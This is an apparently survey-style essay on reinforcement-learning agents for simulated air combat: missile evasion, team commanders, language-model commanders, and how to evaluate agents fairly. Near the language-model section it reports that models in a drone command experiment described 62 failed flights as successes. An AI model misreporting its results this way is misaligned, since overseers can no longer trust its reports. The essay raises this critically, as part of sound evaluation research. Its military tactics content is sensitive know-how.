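Niu, Zhou and Xiong (2025), in *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile*, studied missiles that the aircraft detects only 5 to 15 km away. Their agent knows the missile's exact position and velocity and moves the F-16's control surfaces and throttle itself. It switches between three policies:

- If the missile is more than 8 km away and not roughly behind the aircraft, a turning policy puts it there. The reward favours a steep turn and speed, then level wings as the distance approaches 8 km.
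- If the missile is more than 8 km away and within 30 degrees of straight behind, an escape policy flies away from it. The reward favours a straight, level and fast flight.
- Inside 8 km, a third policy turns hard. The reward favours a steep bank, steady height and a fast change in the direction from the aircraft to the missile.

The last reward follows from how the missile steers. Under *proportional navigation*, a common guidance method, the missile's sideways acceleration is

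$$a = N V_c \dot\lambda$$

where N is a constant, V_c is the closing speed and λ̇ is the rate at which the line between missile and target rotates. If N is 4, V_c is 1,000 m/s and the line rotates at 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per second, the missile has to accelerate at 400 m/s², or about 41 g. The simulated missiles could manage 40 to 50 g. A given sideways speed rotates the line four times as fast at 2 km as at 8 km, which is why hard turns work better when the missile is close.

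Niu and colleagues tested the agent in about 72,000 simulated missile attacks. It escaped 80.9 per cent of the time, compared with 34.1 per cent for a learned policy they rebuilt from another paper and 3.3 per cent for a continuous steep turn. Its escape rate was 85.1 per cent when it detected the missile beyond 8 km, which implies about 71 per cent at shorter distances. It escaped 75.6 per cent of the time against a guidance method that was not used in training.

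Some of these escapes probably happened because the time limit ran out. Each test lasted at most 25 seconds, which Niu and colleagues treat as the missile's working life. An aircraft that starts 15 km ahead of an 800 m/s missile and flies directly away at 280 m/s, the lowest starting speed, is still 2 km ahead when time runs out. An aircraft using the steep turn could never outlast the missile this way because it flies in circles, so the steep turn was an easy method to beat.

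Agents also learn different lessons about altitude in the two simulators. Niu and colleagues gave their missile a constant speed to represent a motor that can fire twice. Because the missile never slows down in dense air, the dive that worked in BVR Gym would lose its main advantage.

### Re-engaging

BVR Gym's duel is the clearest example of an agent that has to survive an attack and keep fighting. Each aircraft carries two missiles, and a fight lasts up to 16 minutes, enough for 96 decisions. The agent observes both aircraft and the launch point of any enemy missile, then chooses a heading and height. Its reward is 1 for a kill and −1 for being shot down, hitting the ground or running out of time.

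The opponent was a behaviour tree that prioritises its own safety. At first, it shot the agent down every time. The agent then learned to get close enough for its first missile to launch, and later used the second. As the agent became better at dodging the opponent's first missile, the opponent fired its second more often. By the end of training, the agent won more fights than it lost.

This is an improvement, but only against one scripted opponent and from one starting position, so the agent may have learned a routine that beats only that script. The agent also gets no more reward for retreating safely than for being shot down, which gives it an incentive to take desperate risks when time is running out.

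### Known tactics and new ones

Most of what these agents learned would be familiar to a fighter pilot. Scukins and colleagues note that pilots practise the same dive and retreat in training. Niu and colleagues taught their policy the hard turn, also a standard manoeuvre, before the rest of its training. Brazilian Air Force pilots who watched recordings of the PPO agents in AsaGym recognised mutual support, coordinated manoeuvres and changes of target from their own training. Nobody had programmed these behaviours, which suggests that the reward encouraged sensible flying.

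In 2023, Dantas and colleagues expected self-play to produce "new air combat tactics never seen before". The agents they reported in 2026 trained against fixed opponents that followed expert-written rules. Self-play was still planned as future work, so their prediction remains untested.

Chinese researchers have done more with self-play. In *Multi-agent hierarchical policy gradient for Air Combat Tactics emergence via self-play*, Sun, Piao and colleagues wanted tactics to emerge without expert knowledge, which is expensive and hard to obtain. Lv, Wang and colleagues combined self-play with imitation learning for combat beyond visual range. An emergent tactic is one that nobody scripted, but pilots may have used it for decades. To show that a tactic is new, researchers would need to check that experienced pilots do not recognise it. They would also need to test it in a second simulator, because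 it might depend on a quirk of one missile model. Outsiders often cannot run these checks because simulators such as WUKONG, which Chinese researchers used to generate long-range tactics, are not public.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an agent would fight better without human ideas about good flying. They based their method on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by self-play and beat an earlier version that had learned from human games. Their agent started with random manoeuvres and used tree search to improve on its network's output. After every 350 fights against itself, it trained on the results. A new network replaced the old one if it won at least six more fights than it lost in a 100-fight match. Training took about 84 hours.

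They then matched the agent against a tree search that scored positions with human-designed formulas for angle, distance, speed and height.

| Starting positions | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | 23 | 17 | 60 |
| Random | 22 | 21 | 57 |

If the two methods were equally good, a gap of at least six wins in 40 decided fights would appear about 43 per cent of the time, so even the better result is weak evidence of an advantage. The agent also took more than three times as long to make each decision. It had learned from scratch to fight about as well as a program with human guidance, which is impressive, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that it had not repeated the success of self-play in Go.

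## Teams of agents and simulated commanders

A pilot in a team has to anticipate the wingman as well as the enemy. This is harder for agents that train together, because the wingman's behaviour changes while they are learning to predict it.

### What changes when several aircraft learn

Suppose two fighters attack one enemy, and the attack works only if they come from opposite sides. If the wingman goes right 80 per cent of the time, the leader succeeds 80 per cent of the time by going left, and training strengthens that choice. But the wingman is learning too. If it switches to going left 70 per cent of the time, the leader's left turn works only 30 per cent of the time, although nothing else has changed. For agent i, the probability that its action a leads from situation s to situation s′ is

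$$P_i(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b}\pi_{-i}(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

where b stands for the actions of all the other aircraft and π₋ᵢ for their policies. The physics, P, stays the same, but every training update changes π₋ᵢ, so what the agent learned earlier can become wrong.

A single policy that controlled the whole team would avoid this problem, but it would have far more choices to explore. In the Swiss group's two-dimensional environment, an aircraft with rockets can choose from 13 turns, nine speeds and four firing options (cannon, rocket, both or neither). That makes 468 possible commands for one aircraft and more than 100 million combinations for three.

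Training a team also requires deciding how to divide the credit for a win. If every aircraft receives the same reward, one that circles at the edge of the fight without contributing earns as much as the one that did the shooting. If each aircraft is rewarded only for its own kills, it gains no reward by acting as bait for a teammate.

Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of unlike aircraft in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. One type was agile and carried rockets, while the other turned more slowly and had only a cannon, though with a longer range. When each aircraft earned only its own reward, both types averaged about 1 point. When each also received half of its teammate's reward, the agile type's average rose and the slower type's fell. Since the slower type's average now included a share of its partner's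 reward, its own fighting must have become much worse. Teams trained this way also did worst in the tests that followed.

In another test, the researchers took 2 points from any aircraft shot down by a teammate, as well as the 2 points the shooter already lost. Friendly fire became rarer, but draws became more common. The researchers kept the original reward because it produced better combat results.

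An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs, but the number of aircraft varies. A team shrinks as it loses aircraft, and an analyst may want to simulate two aircraft in one run and ten in the next. The Swiss group solves this by letting each policy observe only a fixed number of the nearest aircraft.

### Shared training, separate decisions

The usual remedy for the shifting surroundings is *centralised training with decentralised execution*, in which agents train with information they will not have in a fight. The critic, which estimates future reward, receives the whole situation, including every aircraft's observations and actions, so its estimates can account for a wingman that turned the wrong way. The actor, which chooses the actions, receives only its own aircraft's observation. The agents do not need the critic after training, so each aircraft can act without a link to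 the others.

*Multi-agent PPO* applies this idea to PPO. The critic's estimates help to calculate an *advantage* Â, which is positive if an action turned out better than expected. Each actor then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\right)\right],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid o)}$$

where o is the aircraft's own observation and "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2 and an agent had a 30 per cent probability of choosing a turn that worked well, the actor gains nothing by raising that probability above 36 per cent. Small updates are especially useful in a team, because a sudden change in one policy changes the surroundings of all the others.

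In three-against-three fights, Selmonaj and colleagues compared this shared-critic arrangement with two alternatives. A single network that controlled the whole team did worse in both training and tests. Agents that trained entirely separately earned similar rewards in training but fought worse afterwards. The agents with the shared critic still lost some fights, mostly when two aircraft met head-on and fired at the same time.

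### Fighters, escapers and a commander

Like Lockheed Martin's agent, the Swiss group's design uses low-level policies to fly the aircraft and an upper policy to choose between them. The design has gone through three versions.

| | 2023 | May 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated world | Two dimensions | Two dimensions | Three dimensions, with JSBSim |
| Aircraft | Agile type with rockets, slower type without | Same | F-16 and A-4 |
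| Low-level policies | Fight, escape | Fight, escape | Attack, engage, defend |
| Commander observes | 3 enemies, 2 teammates | 2 enemies, 2 teammates | 2 enemies, 1 teammate |
| Commander policies | One for all aircraft | One for all aircraft | One for each type |

All aircraft of one type share the same low-level networks. The networks therefore learn from the experience of every aircraft of that type and can fly a team of any size.

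The *fight* policy earns between 1 and 2 points for a kill, with more for an attack from behind. The group also wanted to reward efficient use of ammunition, but the printed formula gives a larger bonus the more ammunition the aircraft has used.

The *escape* policy only has to keep the aircraft alive. In 2023 it received a small reward for every step the aircraft spent more than 13 km from an enemy. In 2025 the group tested a larger reward of 0.1 per step and found that agents survived longer without it. With that reward, an aircraft could offset the 2-point penalty for being shot down by spending 20 steps, or about two seconds of flight, at a safe distance. The final version has only penalties, so an agent can't offset the penalty for being shot down.

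The fight policy learns through a five-stage curriculum:

1. The opponents hover in one place.
2. They move and fire at random.
3. They follow scripts that attack the nearest aircraft and sometimes flee.
4. They use the policy that the agent learned in stage 3.
5. They use policies drawn at random from the earlier stages.

The last stage is a form of *league play*, in which an agent trains against a collection of policies, as in the Coliseum of the AlphaDogfight Trials.

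The group then freezes the low-level policies and trains the commander in three-against-three fights. For each aircraft, the commander either orders an escape or picks an observed enemy as the target. It decides again after ten steps (about one second), or sooner if something important happens, such as the loss of an aircraft.

The program runs the same commander policy separately for each aircraft, using that aircraft's surroundings, rather than having one commander direct the whole team as the name suggests. No aircraft receives information about the commander's orders to the others, so any coordination has to come from similar responses to overlapping views of the fight.

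### Where the commander helped and where it struggled

Selmonaj and colleagues tested 16 designs for the commander in 2025, running 1,000 three-against-three fights with each. The first row below shows the best design, and each of the other rows shows that design with one feature changed.

| Commander | Wins, per cent | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best design | 63.7 | 16.2 | 20.1 |
| No extra reward for well-timed orders | 55.9 | 20.2 | 23.9 |
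| Cannot choose the target | 53.5 | 18.4 | 28.1 |
| Observes three enemies instead of two | 48.2 | 26.3 | 25.5 |
| One network commands the whole team | 59.1 | 16.5 | 24.4 |

With a third enemy in view, the figure fell from 63.7 to 48.2 per cent even though the commander had more information. Having one more target to choose from probably made the task harder to learn.

This result casts doubt on one of the group's earlier explanations for its main difficulty, which was with larger fights. In 2023, Selmonaj and colleagues found that the commander helped small teams, but that larger fights tended towards draws and equal numbers of wins and losses, much as they would have expected without a commander. They blamed this partly on the commander seeing only three enemies. They also suggested that enemies switched unpredictably between fighting and fleeing, and that one team sometimes had more of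 the stronger aircraft. A wider view might still help in a fight of ten against ten, but the 2025 test gives little reason to expect it.

The 2025 commander won more than half its fights when the teams were equal in size, from two against two up to five against five. When two aircraft faced four, or three faced five, wins, losses and draws were about equally common. Fights of ten against ten and fifteen against fifteen mostly ended in draws, even though the group doubled the time limit, but the commander's side won more of them than it lost.

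Some of these draws result from the scoring. A team wins only if it destroys every enemy, so even a one-sided fight is a draw if one enemy survives. A team with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each enemy, independently of the others, would destroy all three in a small fight 86 per cent of the time, but all 15 in a large one only 46 per cent of the time. A falling win rate therefore doesn't prove that coordination has broken down. Counting the aircraft lost on each side would be more informative.

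Weak opponents also raised the commander's win rates. They had no commander and switched at random between fighting and fleeing, with about three fights for every escape. When they always fought, the commander's win rate fell to nearly 50 per cent and its loss rate rose. Nobody has reported a match between two of this project's trained commanders.

The group also compared its commander with a standard agent that had no hierarchy, and the commander did better. But the standard agent also trained without the curriculum and used one combined reward to learn both fighting and fleeing, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the hierarchy.

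When the agents had a large numerical advantage, aircraft ordered to fight sometimes fled the battle and left the map. The group suspects that the agents had too little training in lopsided fights.

### The three-dimensional version

In October 2025, Selmonaj and colleagues replaced the two low-level policies with three. The *engage* policy earns reward for getting behind an enemy and pointing at it, the *attack* policy for kills, and the *defend* policy for increasing its distance from the enemy:

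$$r_t=\frac{d_{t+1}-d_t}{d_m}$$

Here d is the distance to the enemy and d_m is the size of the map. An aircraft that flies 5 km further away and then comes back gets no net reward. These rewards total at most about 1 point however long it stays away, while the penalty for being shot down is 5 points. The agent can therefore receive frequent feedback without the problem with the earlier distance reward.

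The group trained the low-level policies in duels, first against scripted opponents, then through self-play, then in a league. After the league stage, the F-16's attack policy won 64 per cent of duels against versions that had stopped after self-play and lost 15 per cent, while the A-4's won 56 per cent and lost 19 per cent. On one 32-core computer, the first stage took about ten hours per policy, and each later stage and each commander took up to 30 hours. Training everything in sequence could have taken almost four weeks.

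It also replaced PPO with *simple policy optimisation* (SPO). In PPO, an example can stop having any effect once the policy has moved past the limit. SPO instead applies a penalty that grows as the policy moves further, which pulls it back if it has moved too far. Each entry in the table is based on 1,000 fights.

| Wins / draws / losses, per cent | 3 against 3 | 5 against 5 | 10 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
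| Commander trained with multi-agent SPO | 90 / 3 / 7 | 87 / 4 / 9 | 83 / 6 / 11 |
| Commander trained with multi-agent PPO | 88 / 3 / 9 | 82 / 6 / 12 | 80 / 7 / 13 |
| No hierarchy, trained with SPO | 0 / 2 / 98 | 0 / 5 / 95 | 0 / 6 / 94 |

The commander seems to have overcome its difficulty with larger teams, but the tests allowed ten times as long for each fight as training did, because shorter fights between large teams mostly ended in draws. The aircraft, weapons and opponents also differed, so it is impossible to say how much the commander itself improved.

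The opponents here used the same trained low-level policies but chose between them at random, attacking 70 per cent of the time. Ninety wins to seven losses is therefore good evidence that the commander chooses better than chance. The zero in the bottom row is less informative because Selmonaj and colleagues deliberately left out the curriculum and league play as well as the hierarchy, so the agent met strong opponents before it had learned to fly. It failed even though it could observe the whole battle.

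This commander makes a new decision after at most 15 low-level steps. If each low-level step is one simulator step, it decides at least once every 0.15 seconds, which is far too fast to represent a human officer giving orders by radio.

### A team described as a graph

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A cognitive synergetic hierarchical framework for UAV swarm combat via speculative inference*, handle changing numbers in another way. Their program describes the battle as a graph, with a node for each aircraft and links that hold distances, angles and height differences. During training, the critic gives each neighbour j of aircraft i a score z and turns the scores into weights:

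$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}}}$$

If three neighbours score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third is shot down, the other two weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the same network still works. The method is called *graph attention* because the weights determine how much each neighbour affects the result.

Unlike the Swiss agents, these aircraft share their intentions with each other. They decide one after another within 20 milliseconds, and each receives a summary of the earlier decisions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real radio links across a large team would take longer, and propose smaller groups of three or four. They also train scouts and attackers to behave differently. Without that part of the training, their team's win rate in six-against-six fights fell from 79 to 61 per cent.

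### Language models as commanders

In the same experiment, language models took the commander's place. A program translated the numbers into phrases such as "severe energy deficit" and prompted the model for a decision. The reply had to include an action (evade, intercept or scout) and a style, such as a hard turn. The action selected part of a multi-agent PPO policy, which moved a simulated F-16's controls 50 times a second. If the reply was invalid, the aircraft continued to follow its previous order.

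Wang and colleagues used two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one with 70 billion adjustable weights and one with 7 billion. The large model was accurate but slow, so they had the small one draft a few words at a time and the large one check them. This technique, *speculative decoding*, is faster because the large model can check several words at once in less time than it takes to write them one by one. In the table, an order is sound if it makes tactical sense and the aircraft can fly it.

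| Source of orders | Time per order | Sound orders, per cent | Wins in 6 against 6, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 1,450 ms | 92.4 | 58 |
| Small model | 185 ms | 64.8 | Not reported |
| Both together | 520 ms | 91.1 | 79 |
| No language model | – | – | 45 |

Two aircraft closing at 300 m/s get 435 m nearer to each other while the large model produces an order, and 156 m nearer while the combined system does. With the large model alone, orders to evade often arrived too late.

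The combined system, with its language models, also beat six other methods. It won 88 per cent of its two-against-two fights and 74 per cent at eight against eight, while the best of the six, a learning method designed for air combat, won 78 and 51 per cent. But none of the six was a small trained commander like the Swiss one, which also chooses between a few policies and needs no written reasoning. The comparison with the version that has no language model is fair only if the group retrained the flying policy for it, because the policy was trained to rely on the model's orders.

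Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent, which makes the exact size of the advantage doubtful. Wang and colleagues say that the models issue five orders a second, but at 520 ms per order they could finish only about two, unless they worked on several at once. The rate matters because, in the group's own test, the team won 79 per cent of its fights with five orders a second and 65 per cent with two. The paper also defines an exchange ratio as (average kills + 1) / (average losses + 1). In a two-against-two fight this cannot exceed 3, yet the paper reports 4.12.

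In one failure, the small model ordered a steep climb and the aircraft stalled. The large model analysed the flight afterwards and recommended a slight sideways slip during the climb. The group added this advice to the instructions, and the aircraft succeeded when it flew the same scenario again. Success in one repeated scenario doesn't show that the system would avoid other stalls.

Experiments outside combat have found similar weaknesses. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and Gigli, 2026) tested six language models on four simulated drone missions. Without extra software to support execution, the models were unreliable even on simple tasks. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), models had to hold for about ten seconds, but they came within two seconds of that time in only 26 of 110 trials. A language model has no clock of its own, which is a serious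 drawback for a commander that has to time an attack.

The models in that experiment also reported 62 failed flights as successes. In 23 of these cases, the control software had sent a true but misleading message, most often "success" when it had accepted a command but the drone had not yet moved. Researchers therefore need to judge such a commander by the flight records, not by its own reports.

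Delay matters much less if the language model runs before the fight. *Recent Advances in Transformer and Large Language Models for UAV Applications* (2025) describes a system in which a language model helps design the rewards used to train combat agents. Those agents won 70 per cent of their two-against-two missile fights, but the method depends on good training data and needs a lot of computing power. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *融合大语言模型技术的飞机编队行为智能建模*, use a language model to turn descriptions of formation tactics into state machines and match them to parts of behaviour trees. A person can check the result before the simulation starts. Other systems use language models only to answer questions, such as the assistant in Dantas's *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), which searches tactical manuals.

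## Scoring agents: win rates, ratings and unfamiliar opponents

A win rate depends on what counts as a win. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, simulated long-range fights of two aircraft against two. If a fight reached the 15-minute limit, the team with more aircraft left won. The Swiss group would call the same fight a draw, because its rules require a team to destroy every enemy to win. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, an agent could also win without hitting anything if its opponent flew too low.

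### What a win rate leaves out

Two agents can win equally often and still be very different, as in this invented example.

| Per 100 fights | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 60 | 60 |
| Draws | 35 | 5 |
| Shot down | 4 | 20 |
| Crashed | 1 | 15 |
| Survival rate | 95% | 65% |
| Kill ratio (enemies destroyed per aircraft lost) | 60/5 = 12 | 60/35 = 1.7 |
| Missiles fired per win | 1.5 | 4 |
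| Average time in a firing position | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |

An air force short of aircraft would much prefer agent A. If the only aim was to stop a bomber, the two agents would be equally good, since each fails 40 times. Agent B spends more time in a firing position, the kind of measure that decided Adaptive Maneuvering Logic's fights in 1973, but the extra time doesn't lead to more kills. Its designers should look at its low flying, because it loses almost as many aircraft to crashes as to enemy fire. Pope and colleagues used crash counts in this way. They recorded how often their agent broke the altitude limit against each opponent, and took a high number as a sign that the agent needed a policy with better low-altitude tactics.

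Measures of efficiency depend on how researchers count failures. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation*, Jung, Son and colleagues (2026) trained an F-16 agent with a gun, five missiles and five countermeasures. Against an armed opponent it succeeded in 76.8 per cent of fights, compared with 65.4 per cent for the best of four other methods. They also measured the time to a kill, counting every failure as the full three minutes. Under that rule, an agent that wins 75 per cent of its fights, taking 60 seconds per win, averages 90 seconds. One that wins 60 per cent, taking 45 seconds per win, averages 99 seconds and looks slower although its wins are faster. Reporting the success rate and the time per successful fight separately is clearer.

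### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players, gives each player a single number, R. The difference between two ratings predicts the result:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

Turned round, a win probability p corresponds to a rating gap of

$$\Delta = 400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Falco's 16–4 win in the AlphaDogfight final gives p = 0.8, so the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀ 4, or about 241 points. Lockheed Martin's agent won its semi-final 13–2, but there were 20 fights, so the gap depends on how the other five are counted. If they were draws and each counts as half a win, the gap is about 215 points. If they are left out, it is about 325. Falco's 5–0 win over the pilot gives p = 1 and an infinite gap, which is not a sensible estimate.

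Predictions depend only on the difference between two agents' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change none of them. A rating of 1,500 in one laboratory therefore can't be compared with 1,500 in another unless some of the same opponents took part in both. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) could set perfect play to zero because a program already existed that played its board game perfectly. No perfect agent is available for air combat, so researchers would need to share fixed reference opponents.

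Elo also assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that this fails even in records of human chess. Suppose a head-on shooter beats a tail-chaser, the tail-chaser beats an evader, and the evader beats the head-on shooter, each 70 per cent of the time. Each agent wins half its fights overall, so all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts an even fight for every pair, an error of 20 percentage points.

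Elo's predictions get worse if nine near-copies of the tail-chaser join the tournament. The head-on shooter now meets mostly opponents that it beats, so its rating rises to about 109 points above theirs, while the evader's falls to about 109 points below theirs. Elo now predicts that the head-on shooter will beat the evader 78 per cent of the time, although neither agent has changed and the head-on shooter still wins only 30 per cent of their fights. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) warns about both cycles and copies. Copies are a real risk in air combat, where developers often fill a league with successive versions of the same agent.

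In Lockheed Martin's tests, results also depended on the opponent, though less strongly. Against the most aggressive versions of the full agent, the conservative shooter averaged 28 wins and the aggressive shooter 19. Against the most defensive versions, both averaged 22. A table of results for every pairing would show that the conservative shooter had an advantage only against aggressive opponents, which a single rating for each shooter would hide.

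### How many fights are enough

If an agent wins each fight with probability p, it wins five in a row with probability p⁵. This is 5 per cent when

$$p = 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.55$$

Falco's five wins give a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound of about 55 per cent on its probability of beating that pilot. The result is consistent with an agent that would almost always win or one that would lose four fights in ten.

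The same reasoning applies to rare failures, such as flying below a minimum height or, in mission planning, dipping into a fuel reserve. If the true violation rate is 5 per cent, the chance of seeing no violation in n trials is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1 per cent for 58 trials and 4.8 per cent for 59. So it takes 59 trials without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 5 per cent. A test plan that allows for one violation needs 93 trials.

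Both calculations assume independent trials under fixed conditions. The pilot's fights against Falco met neither assumption very well, because the pilot was learning from one fight to the next and DeMay and colleagues varied the starting height. Simulated trials may not be independent at all. If neither the agent nor the simulator involves any randomness, 59 runs from the same starting position will be identical and count as only one trial. Even with random starts, the result applies only to the range of starts and opponents tested.

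The 16–4 final also gives only a rough estimate of Falco's advantage over its opponent. A 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, puts Falco's win probability between 58 and 92 per cent, which corresponds to an Elo gap of about 59 to 423 points.

Small samples make it especially hard to tell which of two methods is better when their performance is close. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) reports 50 simulation runs per method, in which one conventional planning method succeeded 69 per cent of the time and a standard learning agent 64 per cent. Two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 60 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of that size, the researchers would need about 1,400 runs of each method. One of the reported figures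 must also be wrong or mean something else, because 69 per cent of 50 runs is 34.5 successes.

### Why familiar opponents flatter an agent

More fights against the same opponents make a win rate more precise, but they can't show how the agent would do against different ones. In training, an agent can learn its opponents' habits as well as the skill its designers wanted, and it earns the same reward for winning either way.

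An agent can beat the opponent it trained against and still lose to an unfamiliar one. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two agents in simulated air hockey. They had the same configuration, except that one trained only against a fixed opponent and the other also used self-play. The first beat its training opponent by an average score of 14.5 to 0.1, but lost to the self-play agent by 0.7 to 14.3.

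Han, Cheng and Lv (2024), in *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight*, measured the fall in a dogfight. Their agent chose one of eight standard manoeuvres every second for a simulated F-16, and trained against a rule-based opponent with three optional sets of rules:

- *Protection* made the opponent climb when it was below 1,000 m and fly straight when it was too slow.
- *Escape* made it loop upwards or downwards when an enemy was about to get behind it.
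- *Yo-yo* made it climb or dive slightly during a pursuit to adjust its speed.

Han and colleagues then switched the rules off in different combinations. Each row covers 400 random starts.

| Opponent | Wins, per cent | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sets of rules, as in training | 85.75 | 9.25 | 5.00 |
| Without yo-yo | 85.50 | 9.50 | 5.00 |
| Without escape | 70.00 | 15.25 | 14.75 |
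| Without protection | 55.75 | 31.25 | 13.50 |
| None of the three | 54.00 | 30.50 | 15.50 |

The agent did much worse against opponents with fewer rules, though a pilot would hardly expect those opponents to be better. Han and colleagues attribute this to a tactic they call "dive and chase". The agent drew the fight down until the height rule forced the opponent to climb, then got behind it. The tactic didn't work against opponents without that rule. The table isn't enough to confirm that the height rule was the whole reason, because the same switch also turned off the rule about flying straight at low speed, which may have made the opponent an easy target. (The paper's figures for the opponent without protection add up to 100.5.)

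The agent still won more fights than it lost against every variant, so it had learned some general skill. The opponent in the yo-yo row was hardly new, however. The two aircraft were nearly always too close for it to use a yo-yo, so removing the manoeuvre changed almost nothing. A modified opponent tests general skill only if the modification changes how it fights.

Li and colleagues met a related problem in long-range fights. A version of their agent that trained only against opponents of fixed difficulty had a high win rate in training, which they attributed to overfitting, meaning that the agent had fitted itself to one strategy. This is plausible, but they did not report a match between that version and an unfamiliar opponent, which would have tested the explanation. Their full agent played 1,000 fights against each of several other learning agents and had the advantage over all of them.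 That is a better test than a training curve, although all the agents had trained against the same set of opponents.

Self-play doesn't remove the problem, because an agent and its copies can develop the same weaknesses. If they get worse together, each still wins about half its games. In a simple territory game, *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) reports that an agent's self-play win rate stayed near 50 per cent while its win rate against an outside opponent fell to 21.6 per cent.

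### Testing beyond the training conditions

The most direct test is to freeze the policy and fly it against new opponents. *TempFuser* (2023) describes a dogfight agent that trained against four types of aircraft and then also faced a fifth, the Su-30. This tests whether the agent can handle different aircraft performance, but it is a weaker test of tactics because the simulator's own pilot logic flew all five types. The Su-30 is also a development of the Su-27, one of the four training types. Even weak opponents can cause problems. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of small drones, agents sometimes failed or crashed when the other drone flew erratically or hovered.

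Different starting positions test different skills. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* uses three starts that favour neither side. Aircraft that start face to face have to deal with immediate danger, those that start back to back have time to plan, and those that start side by side, pointing in opposite directions, have to build up an advantage gradually. Pope and colleagues also used starts that favoured one side, and played 25 fights against each of five opponents. Among their low-level policies, the aggressive shooter did best when it began head-on in an attacking position, and the control-zone policy did best from neutral positions.

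To test the effect of noise, researchers can add random errors to the positions and speeds that the agent observes, then increase them until its win rate drops. They should compare win rates over many starts, because a single fight can change from a win to a loss for reasons other than the added noise. For Lockheed Martin's agent, even tiny rounding differences between graphics processors sometimes reversed a result.

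All these tests measure one trained policy. To judge a training method, researchers have to repeat the training with different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the chance events in training. Jung and colleagues used five seeds, and their agent's success rate against the armed opponent had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across the seeds. Han and colleagues trained ten agents and reported that some reached 90 per cent and others only 80, based on 100 test fights. Ten equally good agents could easily differ that much by luck over so few fights.

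Picking the best run makes the method look better than it is. Han and colleagues' chosen agent won 85.75 per cent of its fights in the 400-start test, below the 90 per cent that the best runs had reached earlier. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of agents for a card game, addresses this by testing the selected agents again. Its 20 best agents play 2,000 new games per pair, which reduces the margin of error to about 2 percentage points.

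### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

To find out how badly an agent can lose, a tester can freeze it and train a second agent, called an *exploiter*, solely to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes this method for an agent that plays liar's poker. Because the frozen agent no longer learns, the exploiter's problem stays the same and it can use a fairly small network. The human pilot Banger also tried to exploit a weakness when he attempted to take Falco down to the altitude floor, where earlier versions had crashed.

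If an exploiter trained to beat the agent wins, it has found a real weakness, at least in that simulator. A loss is inconclusive, because the agent may be strong or the exploiter may have trained too little. For this reason, *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) presents its exploiters' results as lower bounds on how much an opponent could gain.

*UC-PSRO* (2026), which uses simulated military drone swarms, illustrates the difficulty. Exploiters were trained to beat two frozen policies, one that had learned against a fixed scripted enemy and one that had learned through self-play. They earned an average reward of −0.39 against the first and +0.24 against the second, so the self-play policy appeared easier to exploit. The result doesn't show which policy is safer to use, because the test had only 20 episodes per policy and the exploiters had only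 80 training updates, which may have been too few, according to the paper.

### Cross-play between small drones

In *cross-play*, researchers save policies from different stages of training or from different training methods, then match every policy on one side against every policy on the other. *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated quadrotors in an arena 6 m wide. The pursuer tries to keep the evader within a 60-degree field of view, and the score is the share of time it succeeds. These drones carry no weapons and fly very differently from a fighter, so the method is more relevant here than the scores.

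In the simplest form of self-play tested, the latest pursuer always trained against the latest evader. The table shows the pursuer's score in two training runs.

| Pursuer | Evader | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of self-play | Start of self-play | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| After 10,000 updates | After 10,000 updates | 0.728 | 0.712 |
| After 20,000 updates | After 10,000 updates | 0.551 | 0.456 |
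| Final | After 10,000 updates | 0.536 | 0.427 |
| Final | Final | 0.909 | 0.793 |

The pursuer got worse against the fixed evader after 10,000 updates, although it seemed to keep improving when compared only within the pairs that trained together. It therefore did not improve steadily against every opponent, though the comparison probably favours the earlier version of the pursuer, which had just been training against an evader like this one.

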